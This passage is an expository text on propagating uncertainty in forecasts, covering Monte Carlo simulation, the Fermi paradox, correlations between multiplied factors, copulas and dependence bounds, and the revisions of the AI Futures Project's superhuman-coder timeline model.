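Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, combine the two in a model that they apply to the costs of 53 technologies. The logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and later years never undo the shock. A forecaster who estimates the trend from past data multiplies any error in it by the number of years ahead. If the trend comes from m past yearly changes, each with a shock of variance K², the error in its estimate has variance K² ÷ m. Looking t years ahead, the variance of the total error is

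K² × (t + t² ÷ m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the uncertain trend. They are equal when t = m, so with ten years of data, the trend becomes the larger source of error for forecasts more than ten years ahead. Farmer and Lafond also found signs that good years tend to follow good years. If so, the shocks cancel less and the error grows faster than the square root of time. An AI forecaster who adds independent random noise each year but treats the average growth rate as known will make long-range forecasts look much more certain than they are.

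### Running the simulation

Caps, lopsided ranges and divisions are awkward to handle by hand but easy in a Monte Carlo simulation. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) sets out the standard procedure in OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide for people who combine uncertain measurements. Applied to the four-factor forecast, it goes like this:

1. Choose the number of draws, say 100,000.
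2. For each draw, pick a random value for every factor from its distribution. For the operations per dollar, pick z from a standard bell curve and compute 5 × 10¹⁸ × e^(0.668z). If the share of the budget comes out above 100%, pick it again.
3. Multiply the four values to get one result for that draw.
4. Sort the 100,000 results from lowest to highest.
5. Read off the summaries. The middle result is the median, the 5,000th and 95,000th are the ends of the 90% range, and the average of all the results is the mean.

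To get a date, the forecaster draws G and g at step 2 and divides at step 3. A draw in which growth stops too early has no arrival date, so it goes at the end of the sorted list. Leaving such draws out would make the forecast too early.

The random error in a simulated average falls with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. Estimating the ends of the range takes more draws than estimating the middle, because few results fall there. OIML advises using at least 10,000 ÷ (1 − p) draws for a range with probability p, which is 100,000 for a 90% range and a million for a 99% range. The forecaster can also keep adding batches of draws until the results change by no more than an acceptable amount.

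A simulation estimates the chance of a rare event well only if enough draws contain the event. If an event has a 1% chance, 10,000 draws will include about 100 cases, give or take 10, which is good enough for most purposes. If it has a 0.01% chance, the same number of draws will include about one case and may well include none. A rough rule is to divide 100 by the probability, which gives a million draws for a 0.01% chance. The mean can also be hard to estimate when the ranges are wide. In the version of the four-factor example where the mean is 200 times the median, a few enormous results determine the average of 10,000 draws, and its standard error is about twice the true mean.

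A cautious upper bound takes far fewer draws than a good estimate, which helps when each run of a model is slow. Jyrkama and Pandey show in *Uncertainty, Sample Size and the 95/95 Tolerance Limit* that 59 draws can be enough to bound the 95th percentile. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the highest result is above it with about 95% confidence. That result may be far above the percentile, so it is a safe upper limit but a poor estimate.

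More draws reduce only the sampling error, not errors in the ranges or shapes that the forecaster made up. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked a mailing list of risk analysts to multiply two numbers, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, with nothing else known about either. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied gave the range 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted to use probabilities, mostly by drawing each number evenly from its range. That method makes the middle of the resulting range look more likely than the ends, though nothing in the question justifies this. Ferson thinks of probabilities as frequencies, and grants that even draws may be reasonable for a single unknown number. AI milestone forecasts mostly involve single unknown numbers, so forecasters can't avoid choosing a shape, but they can run the simulation with two or three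 different shapes and see whether the answer changes.

### The Fermi paradox

The best-known example of how using ranges can change a product comes from astronomy. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, in a galaxy with so many stars, nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations. People usually state this puzzle, now called the Fermi paradox, with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy.

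Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. Each factor is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. With those numbers, the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

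The mean number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But the median is only about 9, and in roughly a quarter of the draws the expected number is below one. The tiny probability came from treating 100 billion stars as separate chances, which they are only if the odds for each star are known. If the odds are unknown, an error in them applies to every star at once, as it did to the two pumps whose failure rates came from the same records.

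For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues used these distributions. In a log-uniform distribution every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely.

| Factor in the Drake equation | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per such star | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of those where life starts | nearly always close to 0 or close to 1 |
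| Fraction of those where intelligence develops | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those that become detectable | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

The fourth row is extreme because nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin. Sandberg and colleagues gave the number of times life starts on a habitable planet a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Life starts on nearly every habitable planet if that number is far above 1 and on almost none if it is far below 1.

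With these inputs, the mean of N was 27 million and the median 0.32. The probability that N is below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, was 52%. The medians of the seven factors multiply to about 2,000, thousands of times the simulated median. The two would match if each factor's logarithm were symmetrically distributed, but the logarithm of the fraction of planets with life is skewed, because the fraction can't exceed 1 but can be almost 0. This skew also keeps the result from being close to log-normal, despite the seven factors.

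They also tried a method that relies less on their own judgement, which was to collect published estimates of each factor, pick one at random per factor, multiply them, and repeat this many times. Most published estimates of N are above 100, but N was below 1 in 30% of the simulated cases.

The software company Lumina rebuilt the model and got 48% where the original had 52%. But the answer changed a lot with the factor for the start of life, whose range Lumina considered implausibly wide. An alternative version from the original paper, which splits that factor into three uncertain quantities, gave 84%. Setting the factor at 16% gave 17%, and assuming that life always starts gave 10%. All of these are far from 10⁻⁴⁴, so the criticism of best guesses still holds. The 52% reflects little more than the possibility that the probability of life starting is extremely small.

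Astronomers disagree about whether it could be that small. Some argue that life probably starts easily because it appeared soon after the Earth formed. Lineweaver and Davis calculated from this, with 95% confidence, that the chance on an Earth-like planet is above 13%. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that they started from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which all but rules out very small chances before any evidence is considered. It gives only one chance in a thousand that the true value is below 0.001. We also couldn't have found ourselves on a planet where life never started, so our own existence may not count as evidence. This is still disputed, and *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) argues that it does count.

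In a blog post also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2019), the astronomer Jason Wright calls the calculation reasonable but "hardly novel", since people have always known that the equation allows for an empty galaxy. Wright adds that it equally allows for very large numbers of civilisations, which is a reason to keep searching. A commenter on Lumina's article complains that the paper avoids the real dispute. If the optimists and the pessimists are given even odds of being right, the chance of being alone comes out at about 50% without anyone having learned anything about life. This is a fair criticism of the 52%, but the paradox arises only if we can be nearly certain that none of the factors is tiny, and nobody has shown that.

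Sandberg and colleagues then asked how the failure to detect other civilisations should change the estimate of each factor. Depending on the type of evidence, the median for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median for how long civilisations stay detectable fell by half at most. Evidence that a product is smaller than expected should mainly lower the estimate of its most uncertain factor. In a log-normal product, the correction on a log scale is divided among the factors in proportion to their variances. In the compute forecast, if algorithmic efficiency is known to within a factor of 30 and the other three factors to within a factor of 3, and the largest run of 2030 turns out to be ten times smaller than the best guess, the forecaster should cut the estimate of algorithmic efficiency nearly sixfold and each of the other three by a factor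 of only 1.2.

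## Deciding how the factors move together

The forecast for the largest training run of 2030 had a range of a factor of 9 either way because the forecaster treated the four factors as independent, so the product of the errors in any two logarithms averaged to zero. In general, that average equals ρ × s₁ × s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two logarithms and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between them. The variance of the logarithm of a product is therefore

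variance = s₁² + s₂² + … + 2 × (ρ₁₂s₁s₂ + ρ₁₃s₁s₃ + …)

with one term in the brackets for every pair of factors. Four factors make six pairs. When all four have the same standard deviation s, the formula shrinks to s² × (4 + 2 × the sum of the six correlations). If every correlation is 0.5, the sum is 3 and the variance is 10s² instead of 4s². Each factor has a range of a factor of 3 either way, so the product has a range of 3 to the power √10, or about 32.

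| Correlation between every pair | 90% range of the product, either way | Mean ÷ median | Chance of a run above 10³² operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | factor of 4 | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| 0 | factor of 9 | 2.4 | 4% |
| 0.2 | factor of 16 | 4.2 | 9% |
| 0.5 | factor of 32 | 9.3 | 14% |
| 1 | factor of 81 | 35 | 19% |

The median is 10³¹ operations in every row, and so is the range of each separate factor.

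Negative correlation narrows the range, as the first row shows. In an example from *The Banker's Handbook on Credit Risk*, revenue is price times quantity, and its standard deviation is 0.145 if the two are unrelated, 0.189 if their correlation is 0.9 and 0.072 if it is −0.9. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) works through a made-up airline whose owner is considering buying an aircraft. Higher ticket prices go with fewer hours flown and emptier planes, while hours flown and seats filled rise together. The expected profit is about $12,400 with or without these correlations. The standard deviation is $20,206 with them, but $23,628 if the analyst treats everything as independent, which is 17% too high.

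### How strong a correlation has to be to matter

Risk analysts have argued about this since the early 1990s. In *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992) looked for rules of thumb about when an analyst can safely leave correlations out. According to Clemen and Reilly's summary, this is safe when the correlations are weak, when the analyst is fairly sure of the variables concerned, or when those variables hardly affect the result. In the compute forecast, for example, if algorithmic efficiency is uncertain by a factor of 30 and the other three factors by only 1.2, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair widens the product's range from a factor of 30 to 40. When all four were uncertain by a factor of 3, the same correlation widened it from 9 to 32.

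In *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) concluded that the shape of the input distributions probably matters more than the correlations between them. They added, multiplied and divided pairs of variables with four different distribution shapes, and found that correlation had little effect on the main part of the resulting distribution unless both the correlation and the variances were large.

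AI forecasts usually involve large variances and often more than two factors. Replacing the four log-normal distributions with log-uniform ones that have the same 90% ranges raises the chance of a run above 10³² operations from 4% to 5%, whereas a correlation of 0.5 between the log-normal factors raises it to 14%. Both choices matter a great deal further into the tail. The chance of a run above 10³³ operations is about 1 in 140,000 with independent log-uniform factors, 1 in 3,500 with independent log-normal ones, and 1 in 70 with log-normal ones correlated at 0.5.

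Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, list sixteen myths about dependence, including the claim that analysts can safely ignore small correlations. They accept that this is roughly true for the mean of a simple sum or product. But they object that risk analysts mostly care about the extremes, and that the paper by Smith and colleagues "has been widely overextended and abused". So the two sides disagree less than it seems, and a forecaster who only wants the median can often ignore weak correlations.

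How many factors there are also matters, and the best evidence on this comes from people who estimate the cost of large projects by adding up many items. Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, considers a project with 100 cost items whose true correlation is 0.2. An estimator who treats them as independent understates the standard deviation of the total by nearly 80%. For n equally uncertain items the understatement is

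1 − 1 ÷ √(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

which for four items at the same correlation is only 21%. The formula applies equally to the logarithms of factors. Splitting a forecast more finely can therefore shrink its range without any new evidence. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is uncertain by a factor of 30, and a forecaster divides it into ten equal parts, each uncertain by a factor of 1.4. If the parts move in lockstep, the range is still a factor of 30. If the forecaster multiplies them as independent, it falls to a factor of 3.

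Correlation sometimes has little effect on the result. *Correlation between Cost Elements*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares two simulations of an airframe's cost. Adding a correlation of 0.9 between related items moved the median from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion and raised the 80th percentile by $24 million, which is less than 1%. GAO still tells estimators never to ignore correlation. The effect was small here because the total was already known quite precisely, which is rarely true of AI forecasts.

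Smart adds that nobody can avoid choosing a correlation, because the variance formula contains one. Leaving it out amounts to choosing zero, as Harris (2023) also says in *One Number to Correlate Them All*.

### Where dependence comes from in AI forecasts

The most obvious source of correlation is a common driver that moves several factors at once. The main one is investment, which pays for both chips and algorithmic research. Investment can also push two factors in opposite directions. If every company buys chips at the same time, chips may become more expensive, so a dollar buys fewer operations just when budgets are largest.

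A forecaster should estimate the correlation for each pair of factors. Suppose it is 0.5 between the budget and algorithmic efficiency, −0.3 between the budget and operations per dollar, and zero for the other four pairs. The six correlations add up to 0.2, so the product's range is a factor of 10, hardly different from the factor of 9 under independence. Skipping pairs is risky because, as Ferson and colleagues show, X can be independent of Y, and Y of Z, while X and Z always move together.

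Errors can also be correlated because several inputs share a source or outlook. A forecaster might take the growth of both spending and efficiency from one team that expects fast progress, or ask a single language model for all four ranges. This correlation enters the variance formula in the same way as correlation from a common driver such as investment. Using a separate source for each factor reduces the first kind of correlation, but not the second, so a fall in investment could still affect several factors at once.

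### When one factor is a residual

Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress as a residual. They measure how much more capable AI systems have become, express this as growth in effective compute, divide by the growth in physical compute, and attribute what is left over to better algorithms.

Suppose last year's gains in capability were worth a 20-fold increase in effective compute, and physical compute seems to have grown fivefold. Algorithms then seem to have improved fourfold. If physical compute actually grew only fourfold, algorithms improved fivefold, and the product is still 20.

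Now suppose the researchers know the combined growth factor of 20 to within a factor of 1.2 either way and the growth in physical compute to within a factor of 1.5. The residual contains both errors, so it is uncertain by a factor of 1.56. A forecaster who takes the two growth rates from a report and multiplies them as if their errors were independent will get 20 to within a factor of 1.8. The correct range is still a factor of 1.2, because the errors in the two rates have a correlation of −0.91. If the forecaster projects the same rates over five years, the independent calculation gives a range of a factor of 20 either way, while the correct range is a factor of 2.5.

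The errors cancel only while the two rates stay in the same proportion. Suppose an electricity shortage limits physical compute to twofold growth a year from now on, while algorithms keep improving at their old rate. A forecaster who believes that compute used to grow fivefold a year and algorithms fourfold will expect effective compute to grow 2 × 4, or eightfold, a year. If compute really grew fourfold and algorithms fivefold, effective compute will grow 2 × 5, or tenfold, a year. After five years the forecast will be too low by a factor of about three.

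It is therefore better to do the division inside the simulation. Each run draws the past growth in capability and the past growth in physical compute, then divides the first by the second to get the rate of algorithmic progress. This produces the negative correlation automatically. GAO gives similar advice about costs. If an estimator calculates the cost of training staff as a share of the cost of hardware, the simulation will correlate the two, and the estimator doesn't have to specify the correlation.

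Estimates of past compute and past algorithmic progress can err in opposite directions. The forecaster may still need a positive correlation between future compute and future algorithmic progress, because more compute for experiments would speed up algorithmic research.

### Modelling the cause

When a forecaster knows how one factor affects another, the most direct method is conditioning, which means drawing the factors in order and letting each range depend on the values already drawn. For example, if the simulation draws the developer's budget first, the best guess for the gain in efficiency could be 50 × √(budget ÷ $400 billion), so a budget of $1,200 billion raises it from 50 to 87. If the remaining uncertainty is a factor of 2.6 either way, efficiency overall keeps its old range of a factor of 3 either way, and its correlation with the budget is 0.5.

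Conditioning without such a formula takes a lot of work. If each of the four factors can be low, middling or high, and the forecaster sets a separate range for every combination of the earlier factors' values, they must set 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 ranges. Clemen and Reilly still prefer conditioning when an expert understands what causes what, particularly when each variable has only a few possible outcomes, as the steps in a chain of events do.

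Modelling the common driver takes fewer judgements. In the compute forecast, each run of the simulation could draw one random number for the investment climate, multiply all four factors by it, and then multiply each factor by a separate random number of its own. If both kinds of multiplier are uncertain by a factor of 2.17 either way, each factor is uncertain by a factor of 3, as before. In the product, the four separate multipliers partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of a factor of 4.7. The shared multiplier is applied four times, so its uncertainty grows to a factor of 2.17⁴, or 22. Together they give a factor of 32, the same as a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of factors.

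GAO recommends a version of this for cost estimates, called the risk driver method. The estimator lists risks and assigns each one to all the cost items it would affect. When a risk occurs in a simulation run, it affects all of those items, so the estimator doesn't have to estimate correlations pair by pair.

A forecaster can model a shared outlook in much the same way. If several inputs come from a poll, as in Epoch AI's 2023 model, the forecaster can pick one respondent for each run and use all of that person's answers, which keeps optimists' answers together. This works only if the respondents disagree. If they are all optimistic or all pessimistic, the forecaster has to add a shared multiplier by hand and guess its size.

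Ferson and colleagues think it is impractical to model the cause of every dependence, as some analysts want to do. They give the example of estimating the risk that an exploding rocket booster from Cape Canaveral sets fire to the Everglades. The analyst would need a model of how the booster breaks up, and a meteorologist's expertise to explain why wind, humidity and the time of year vary together. An AI forecaster who tried to model the causes of investors' moods would have the same problem.

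### Imposing a correlation

A forecaster who believes that two factors move together but can't model the reason can impose a rank correlation in the simulation. Rank correlation compares how values rank by size instead of the values themselves. If one quantity always rises when the other does, their rank correlation is 1, however curved the relationship. Ferson and colleagues plot such a case in which the ordinary correlation is only 0.655. Rank correlation suits multiplied forecasts because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the values.

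Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published the most widely used method in 1982. The computer first draws a column of values for each factor separately. It then makes a table of random numbers that have the desired correlations, and puts each factor's values in the same rank order as the table's matching column. If the 40th number in the table's first column is the largest there, the largest value of the first factor moves to row 40. This changes how the factors' values are paired but keeps each factor's distribution the same.

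A copula does the same job with a formula. It is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, and it contains all the information about how the variables depend on each other. Clemen and Reilly use the normal copula, which borrows its pattern of dependence from correlated bell curves. To give the budget and algorithmic efficiency a rank correlation of 0.5, a simulation would do the following in each run:

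1. Convert the rank correlation to an ordinary one with r = 2 × sin(π × 0.5 ÷ 6), which gives 0.518.
2. Draw two independent numbers from a standard bell curve, say 1.5 and 0.2.
3. Keep the first, and replace the second with 0.518 × 1.5 + √(1 − 0.518²) × 0.2, which is 0.95.
4. Convert both to percentiles of the bell curve, here the 93rd and the 83rd.
5. Read off the values at those percentiles of each factor's own distribution. The budget is about $1,090 billion and the efficiency gain about 94.

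The distributions can have any shape, so the method works even for a factor with a cap, such as the share of the budget. If every factor is log-normal, the forecaster can skip steps 4 and 5 and draw correlated logarithms directly, as *Monte Carlo Technique with Correlated Random Variables* does for the costs of a construction project.

The correlations also have to be possible together. If A rises strongly with both B and C, then B and C can't be strongly negatively correlated. Four factors can't all have pairwise correlations below −1/3, because the sum of the standardized factors would have a negative variance. Ferson and colleagues warn that some simulation software doesn't check for this.

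A more serious weakness is that copulas with the same correlation can differ in how often they put factors at extremes together. With a normal copula and a correlation of 0.5, two factors are both in their top 5% about 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.25% if they are independent. With other copulas that have the same correlation, this could happen as often as 5% of the time. If a forecaster thinks that one event, such as a government taking over AI development in wartime, would push every factor to an extreme, modeling that event as a common driver is better than relying on a normal copula.

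Even if the correlation between two factors is exactly zero, the probability of a combined result can vary widely. When Ferson and colleagues add two random whole numbers between 1 and 25, the chance of a total below 14 is 12% if the numbers are independent, and anywhere from zero to about 40% if they are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

### Choosing the number

Forecasters rarely have data on how AI's factors move together, so they have to judge the correlation. Clemen and Reilly describe two questions that help:

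- Imagine two possible futures, in one of which the budget is larger. What is the chance that algorithmic efficiency is also higher in that one? If the answer is P, the correlation is sin(π × (2P − 1) ÷ 2). An answer of two in three gives 0.5.
- Suppose the budget turned out to be at the 90th percentile of its range. At what percentile would you now expect efficiency? The rank correlation is the distance of the answer from 50, divided by 40. An answer of the 70th percentile gives 0.5.

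They tested both methods, along with asking for the correlation directly, on 58 business students who judged three pairs of share prices and indices. The three methods were about equally accurate, with an average error of about 0.25. The students underestimated the two strongest correlations. For the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones index, the actual correlation was 0.95 and the average answers ranged from 0.77 to 0.81. Clemen and Reilly suspect that the question about two futures may work less well for one-off events like global warming, and the arrival of advanced AI is surely a one-off event too.

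An error of 0.25 in a correlation may be tolerable. When the airline's correlations were changed by that much in every possible combination, the standard deviation of profit stayed within 13% of the original in half of the cases. Across all sorts of correlations, the standard deviation ranged from $9,493 to $45,215, so a rough judgement of the correlations was worth having in this example.

Cost estimators who don't know the correlation often use a default, and the recommended values range from 0.2 to 0.63. Smart shows that they vary because the best default depends on how error is measured. He assumes that the true correlation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and finds the default that minimizes the expected error in the total's standard deviation. For a very large number of items, that default is 0.25 if the error is a percentage of the true standard deviation, 0.63 if it is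 a percentage of the assumed one, and 0.5 if it is the plain difference. For four factors, his formulas give 0.42, 0.58 and 0.5 respectively, so the choice of measure hardly matters. A default of 0.5 is therefore reasonable for the compute forecast, provided the forecaster has good reason to think that the correlations are positive and has already dealt with any residuals.

### Bounds that assume nothing

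A forecaster can also calculate the range of answers that any dependence could produce. If two events have probabilities a and b, the chance that both happen lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. They can't both happen more often than the less likely one does, and they must sometimes happen together if their probabilities add up to more than 1. Ferson and Siegrist use events with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, which give a range of 0 to 0.2. A forecaster who is sure that the dependence is positive can raise the lower bound to 0.06, the answer under independence. The range is narrower for likely events. If two events each have a probability of 0.9, the chance that both happen is between 0.8 and 0.9, and independence gives 0.81.

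Similar bounds exist for quantities. For example, two log-normal factors might each have a 90% range from a third of the best guess to three times it. The chance that their product reaches nine times its best guess is 1% if they are independent and 5% if they move in lockstep. The upper bound is 10%, so lockstep isn't the worst case. In the worst case, whenever one factor is in its top tenth, so is the other, but within that tenth the highest values of one go with the lowest values of the other. Every such pair multiplies to at least nine times the best guess.

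Ferson and colleagues apply the method to a pressure tank with six parts that can fail. The standard calculation, which assumes independence, gives a 3.5 in 100,000 chance that the tank bursts each time someone uses it. With no assumption about dependence, the chance is between 3 and 14 in 100,000, which is still informative. The bounds are less informative for a chain of unlikely steps. Five steps with a 30% chance each have a joint probability of 0.24% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 30% with no assumption about dependence. That range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but it shows how much the 0.24% depends on assuming independence.

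## Simulating a timeline with many uncertain inputs

Published forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone often combine ten or more uncertain inputs in a simulation, which makes it hard to see which inputs most affect the date. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model, has publicly revised its timeline model several times since 2025, and these revisions show how changing one input or equation affects the date.

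The first version appeared in April 2025 alongside AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, roughly an AI system that programs as well as a leading company's best engineers and 30 times as fast. They worked from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability the horizon was about 15 minutes. They expected it to double in 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. The superhuman coder would arrive soon after the horizon reached a target, which Jurkovic set at a month and a half of human work and Lifland at ten years.

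Each run of the simulation drew a doubling time and other inputs from log-normal distributions. In about 40% of runs, the horizon grew exponentially, so every doubling took the same time. In about another 40%, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The program then shortened the resulting timeline to allow for AI speeding up AI research. Two inputs were fixed, with every run starting from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes and every accelerating run using exactly 10% as the reduction per doubling.

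### A curve that reaches infinity

On the accelerating curve, if the first doubling takes a time T, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. The time for n doublings is T × S, where

S = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying S by 0.9 moves every term one place along, so subtracting 0.9S from S leaves only 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That makes S equal to (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1, and therefore

time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

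As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total time approaches T ÷ 0.1. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. The starting horizon and the target only determine n, so neither can delay the date beyond 45 months.

This table gives the wait in months from a horizon of 15 minutes, counting 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out any speed-up from AI research.

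| Time saved on each doubling | Target of 1.5 months | Target of 10 years | Any target at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | no limit |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but only 8 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

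The accelerating curve also sets a minimum probability of an early date, however long the target horizon. About half of the doubling times in the simulation were below 4.5 months, so in about half of the runs on that curve, or a fifth of all runs, the horizon passed every possible target within 45 months. Even if Lifland and Jurkovic had set the target at a million years, they would have found a 20% chance of reaching it by about the start of 2029.

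### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, centred on this curve. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date stayed in 2026, because on the 10% curve the 36 doublings this adds lengthen the wait for Jurkovic's target only from 29 months to just under 45.

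As titotal granted, an equation can behave oddly at extremes and still work over a short period. The objection was that Lifland and Jurkovic had little evidence for this curve over any other. To illustrate this structural uncertainty, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other only a few months.

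titotal also ran the model backwards. The equation for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the recent speed-up was 3% to 30%. The authors had set the present speed-up at about 10%, which matched that estimate, without noticing what the same equation implied about earlier years.

A second version of the model began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. In the write-up, a curve fitted to past scores gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027. The code instead used ranges entered by hand, September 2025 to January 2031 by Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 by Jurkovic. Lifland explained that the fitted curve had informed these judgements, but a reader of the write-up could easily have taken them for results of the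 fit.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, thanked titotal with a $500 bounty and agreed to correct several points, including a published graph that didn't represent the model's typical output. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration but kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They reasoned that an AI system that beats humans at tasks of every length might have no finite horizon, so the trend should eventually bend upwards. They also accepted that METR's measure might never become infinite, because it is based on how often a system succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person.

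Lifland had revised the model on 8 June, before the critique came out. The new version replaced the single value of 10% with a range, and its two methods had medians of 2029 and 2030, compared with 2027 and 2028 in the April version. It still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%.

The deeper disagreement was about whether to model things that nobody has measured. Lifland thinks forecasters should include every important effect and estimate it as well as they can. There is a good case for this, since leaving an effect out means setting it to zero. But titotal is right that each added guess gives forecasters another way to reach, perhaps unknowingly, a date that already seemed right to them. Lifland agreed that the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

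### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when an input changes. The simplest method is to move one input at a time from one end of its range to the other while keeping the rest at their middle values. The example below applies this method to the 10% curve with Jurkovic's target, where the middle values give a wait of 29 months. The ranges for the last three inputs are illustrative.

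| Input | Range tried | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 16 to 59 |
| Time saved on each doubling | 15% to 0% | 24 to 45 |
| Target | 1.5 months to 10 years | 29 to 37 |
| Starting horizon | 30 to 7.5 minutes | 28 to 31 |

Of the two inputs without a range, the 10% affected the result a great deal and the 15 minutes hardly affected it. A forecaster with limited time should work on the doubling time first. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 135 days during 2025, 185 days during 2024 and 210 days over the longer history. If doublings are steady, these three estimates from the same graph give waits of 44, 61 and 69 months.

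An input that can safely be treated as a fixed number one year may be too uncertain for that the next. By early 2026, METR's task set had too few long tasks to measure the best systems well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. A model that starts from exactly 12 hours omits this uncertainty.

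Moving one input at a time can miss interactions between inputs. The choice of target changes the date by 8 months on the accelerating curve and 28 on the other, so a forecaster who tested it only on the accelerating curve would think it unimportant. Forecasters can instead save the inputs of every simulation run with its result, then compare the fifth of runs with the lowest values of an input to the fifth with the highest. The difference shows how much the date depends on that input when everything else varies too. This only works for inputs that vary. The 10% was the same in every run of the April 2025 simulation, so analyzing the output could not have shown how much depended on it.

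### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model replaced calendar time with effective compute as the predictor of METR's time horizon. It projects the leading company's computing power and research staff. The forecaster chooses the time horizon at which AI could take over a company's coding, and the fitted relation gives the effective compute needed to reach it. In the model, AI does a growing share of the coding, which speeds up research, so effective compute reaches that level sooner.

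With Lifland's median inputs, the April 2025 model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder on its accelerating curve. The December model gave December 2031. (Compared with the old model's exponential curve, which gave September 2028, the move was a little over three years.) The authors divided the five-year difference like this:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly about how the time horizon grows | about 1 year later |
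| Less speed-up from AI doing research before the superhuman coder | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Compute for experiments as a separate limit on research | about 1 year later |

The two-year correction had two parts. The old model contained an unnoticed assumption that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would permanently improve twice as fast. But new improvements become harder to find as a field advances, so the gain from doubling research speed wears off. The old model also overstated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived, and a coding error caused about half of that overstatement.

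All four changes moved the date later. If the changes were unrelated and equally likely to go either way, all four would agree one time in eight, so the pattern alone isn't strong evidence of bias. But three of the four added something that slows progress and was missing from the April model: diminishing returns, slower growth in resources and limited compute for experiments. People trying to explain how progress might accelerate may think first of what speeds it up. Giving each input in the April model a wider range would not have added the missing factors. The new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the April model's median date.

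### Linking short timelines to fast takeoff

The AI Futures Model also covers takeoff, the stage after AI takes over coding. The speed of takeoff depends largely on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The ratio b summarises this effect. If AI did all the research and improved only in taste, each doubling of research speed would take b times as long as the one before. Progress would keep accelerating if b were below 1 and slow down if b were above 1.

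In the median case b is about 1.2. It is below 1 in 38% of runs, and in 17% it is below 0.7, the value in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. Among runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have b below 0.7.

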